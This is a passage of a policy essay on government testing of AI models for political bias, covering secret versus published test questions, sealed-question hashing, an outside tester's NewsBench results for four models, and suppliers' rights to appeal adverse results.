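A model trained to do well on a bias test may learn a shortcut, such as hedging everything. Phan and colleagues trained on both of their measures at once to prevent this, but they acknowledge that if the left-wing and right-wing reference answers are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. Publishing a slanted government test could therefore help developers adopt its slant, though it could also make the slant easier for critics to see.

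The economist Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed checks. If there are few police, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads. If there are many, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, keeping their locations secret makes drivers obey the law everywhere. Losing a federal contract is a heavy penalty and changing a system prompt is easy, which favours keeping the questions secret. But this reasoning assumes that drivers know the speed limit, and GSA's March draft let the government withhold its methods as well as its questions, which is closer to keeping the limit itself secret.

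| | Full secrecy | Full publication | Published method, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers train on the questions? | Only if they leak | Yes | Only if they leak or after release |
| Can developers find out what the tester wants? | No | Yes | Yes, from the rules and sample questions |
| Can outsiders check for slant? | No | Yes, before the test | Partly before the test, fully after release |
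| Main risk | The tester hides a biased or faulty test | The model passes without improving elsewhere | The hidden questions differ from the samples |

The third option seems best for a government buyer. Cruz and Aji propose a version of it modelled on the academic olympiads. The organisers publish the rules, seal the questions and require developers to commit to a final version of their model. They also publish a hash of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. After running every model in the same way, they release the questions and the scoring software. The hash prevents the tester from secretly replacing questions after seeing the results, but it does not show that the original questions were fair.

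An agency that tests models repeatedly would need new questions. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers might also expose the questions, because every prompt goes to those servers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, divides its questions into a public set, a secret set for the official ranking and a reserve of 672 questions in case the secret set leaks.

Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions can reveal training to the test, but the evidence is rarely conclusive. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, the public score ranged from 0.8 points below the private score to 9.6 points above it. *MCP-Atlas* treats a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. On *AusClinBench*, models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions, so a gap can also arise because one set of questions is harder.

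### An outside tester and its standards

If the agency that buys a model also tests it, officials who favour a vendor can choose questions that suit that vendor. If another agency runs the test, the buyer no longer chooses the questions, but the same administration still does. An organisation outside government would be more independent, provided its income does not depend on pleasing the government or the developers.

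*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from Forum AI, shows what such a tester could do. Its authors include Andrew Hall, who objects to companies grading themselves, and Jillian Fisher, who led the paper arguing that full neutrality is impossible. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote the standards, and other specialists applied them to sample answers. Forum AI chose panels with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds so that the standards would not reflect one faction's preferences.

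The standards for neutrality depend on the type of question. A model should carry out a request to argue one side, correct a false premise without overcorrecting, and give a balanced answer to a question about values. The experts applied these standards independently and agreed fairly well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Forum AI then adjusted an AI judge until it closely matched the experts' verdicts. On about 160 new answers, the judge scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

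In May 2026, Forum AI tested four models on 3,135 prompts.

| Model | Answers judged neutral | Direction of the failures | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | Left 4.9 times as often as right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | Left 12.7 times as often as right | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | Left 15.5 times as often as right | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | Right 4.2 times as often as left | 57.1% |

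Reporting neutrality and accuracy separately matters because GPT-5.5 ranks third on neutrality but leads by a wide margin on accuracy. The accuracy figures are less certain, though. The experts' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39, and the AI judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted.

Forum AI replaces about 500 prompts each month, which keeps the test current and makes it harder to train for. But it does not publish its full procedure for judging neutrality, so a developer could not trace exactly why an answer failed. The test also measures bias only in terms of the American left and right, and it uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies under test, to judge whether an answer is neutral and which way it leans. Grok's results show how much the choice of standard matters. Most of its partisan failures on NewsBench leaned right, but the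 same model often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test.

### Evidence and an appeal before a penalty

A supplier can contest a result only if it knows how the tester reached it. Before imposing a penalty, an agency could give the supplier the failed prompts and answers, the judge's version and instructions, and the results from other combinations. It could then allow the supplier time to respond and have someone outside the buying office decide the appeal. GSA's June draft would have required part of this disclosure by making the government reveal the benchmarks behind an adverse action.

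The supplier should also be able to demand a rerun. Yorke's results suggest that a single failed answer is weak evidence, since the same judge may reach a different verdict next time. The questions may also be faulty. Cruz and Aji describe a maths test on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After researchers corrected the test, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude.

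A right to appeal has limits. If the agency releases its questions as evidence, it needs new ones for the next test. If a model is giving the public false voting dates, the agency may need to suspend it immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The largest gap is that the right protects suppliers only when the government admits that it is penalising them for the result. The agency can avoid an appeal by letting the contract expire or choosing another vendor without mentioning the test.

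### Deciding which values count as neutral

None of these safeguards defines neutrality. Even if opposing groups choose the questions, an independent organisation runs the test and the supplier can appeal, someone still has to decide whether a model should match public opinion, stay halfway between the parties or follow expert consensus. A robustness report can include all three standards, but people must decide which standards belong in it and how many a model has to meet. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are "themselves debatable", even though their experts applied them consistently.

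Elected officials have a reasonable claim to choose the standard for judging the models the government buys. An administration that announced it would judge models by public opinion could follow every safeguard described here and still penalise answers that defend an unpopular minority. Voters and courts would at least know which standard it had chosen, and suppliers could check that it applied that standard equally.
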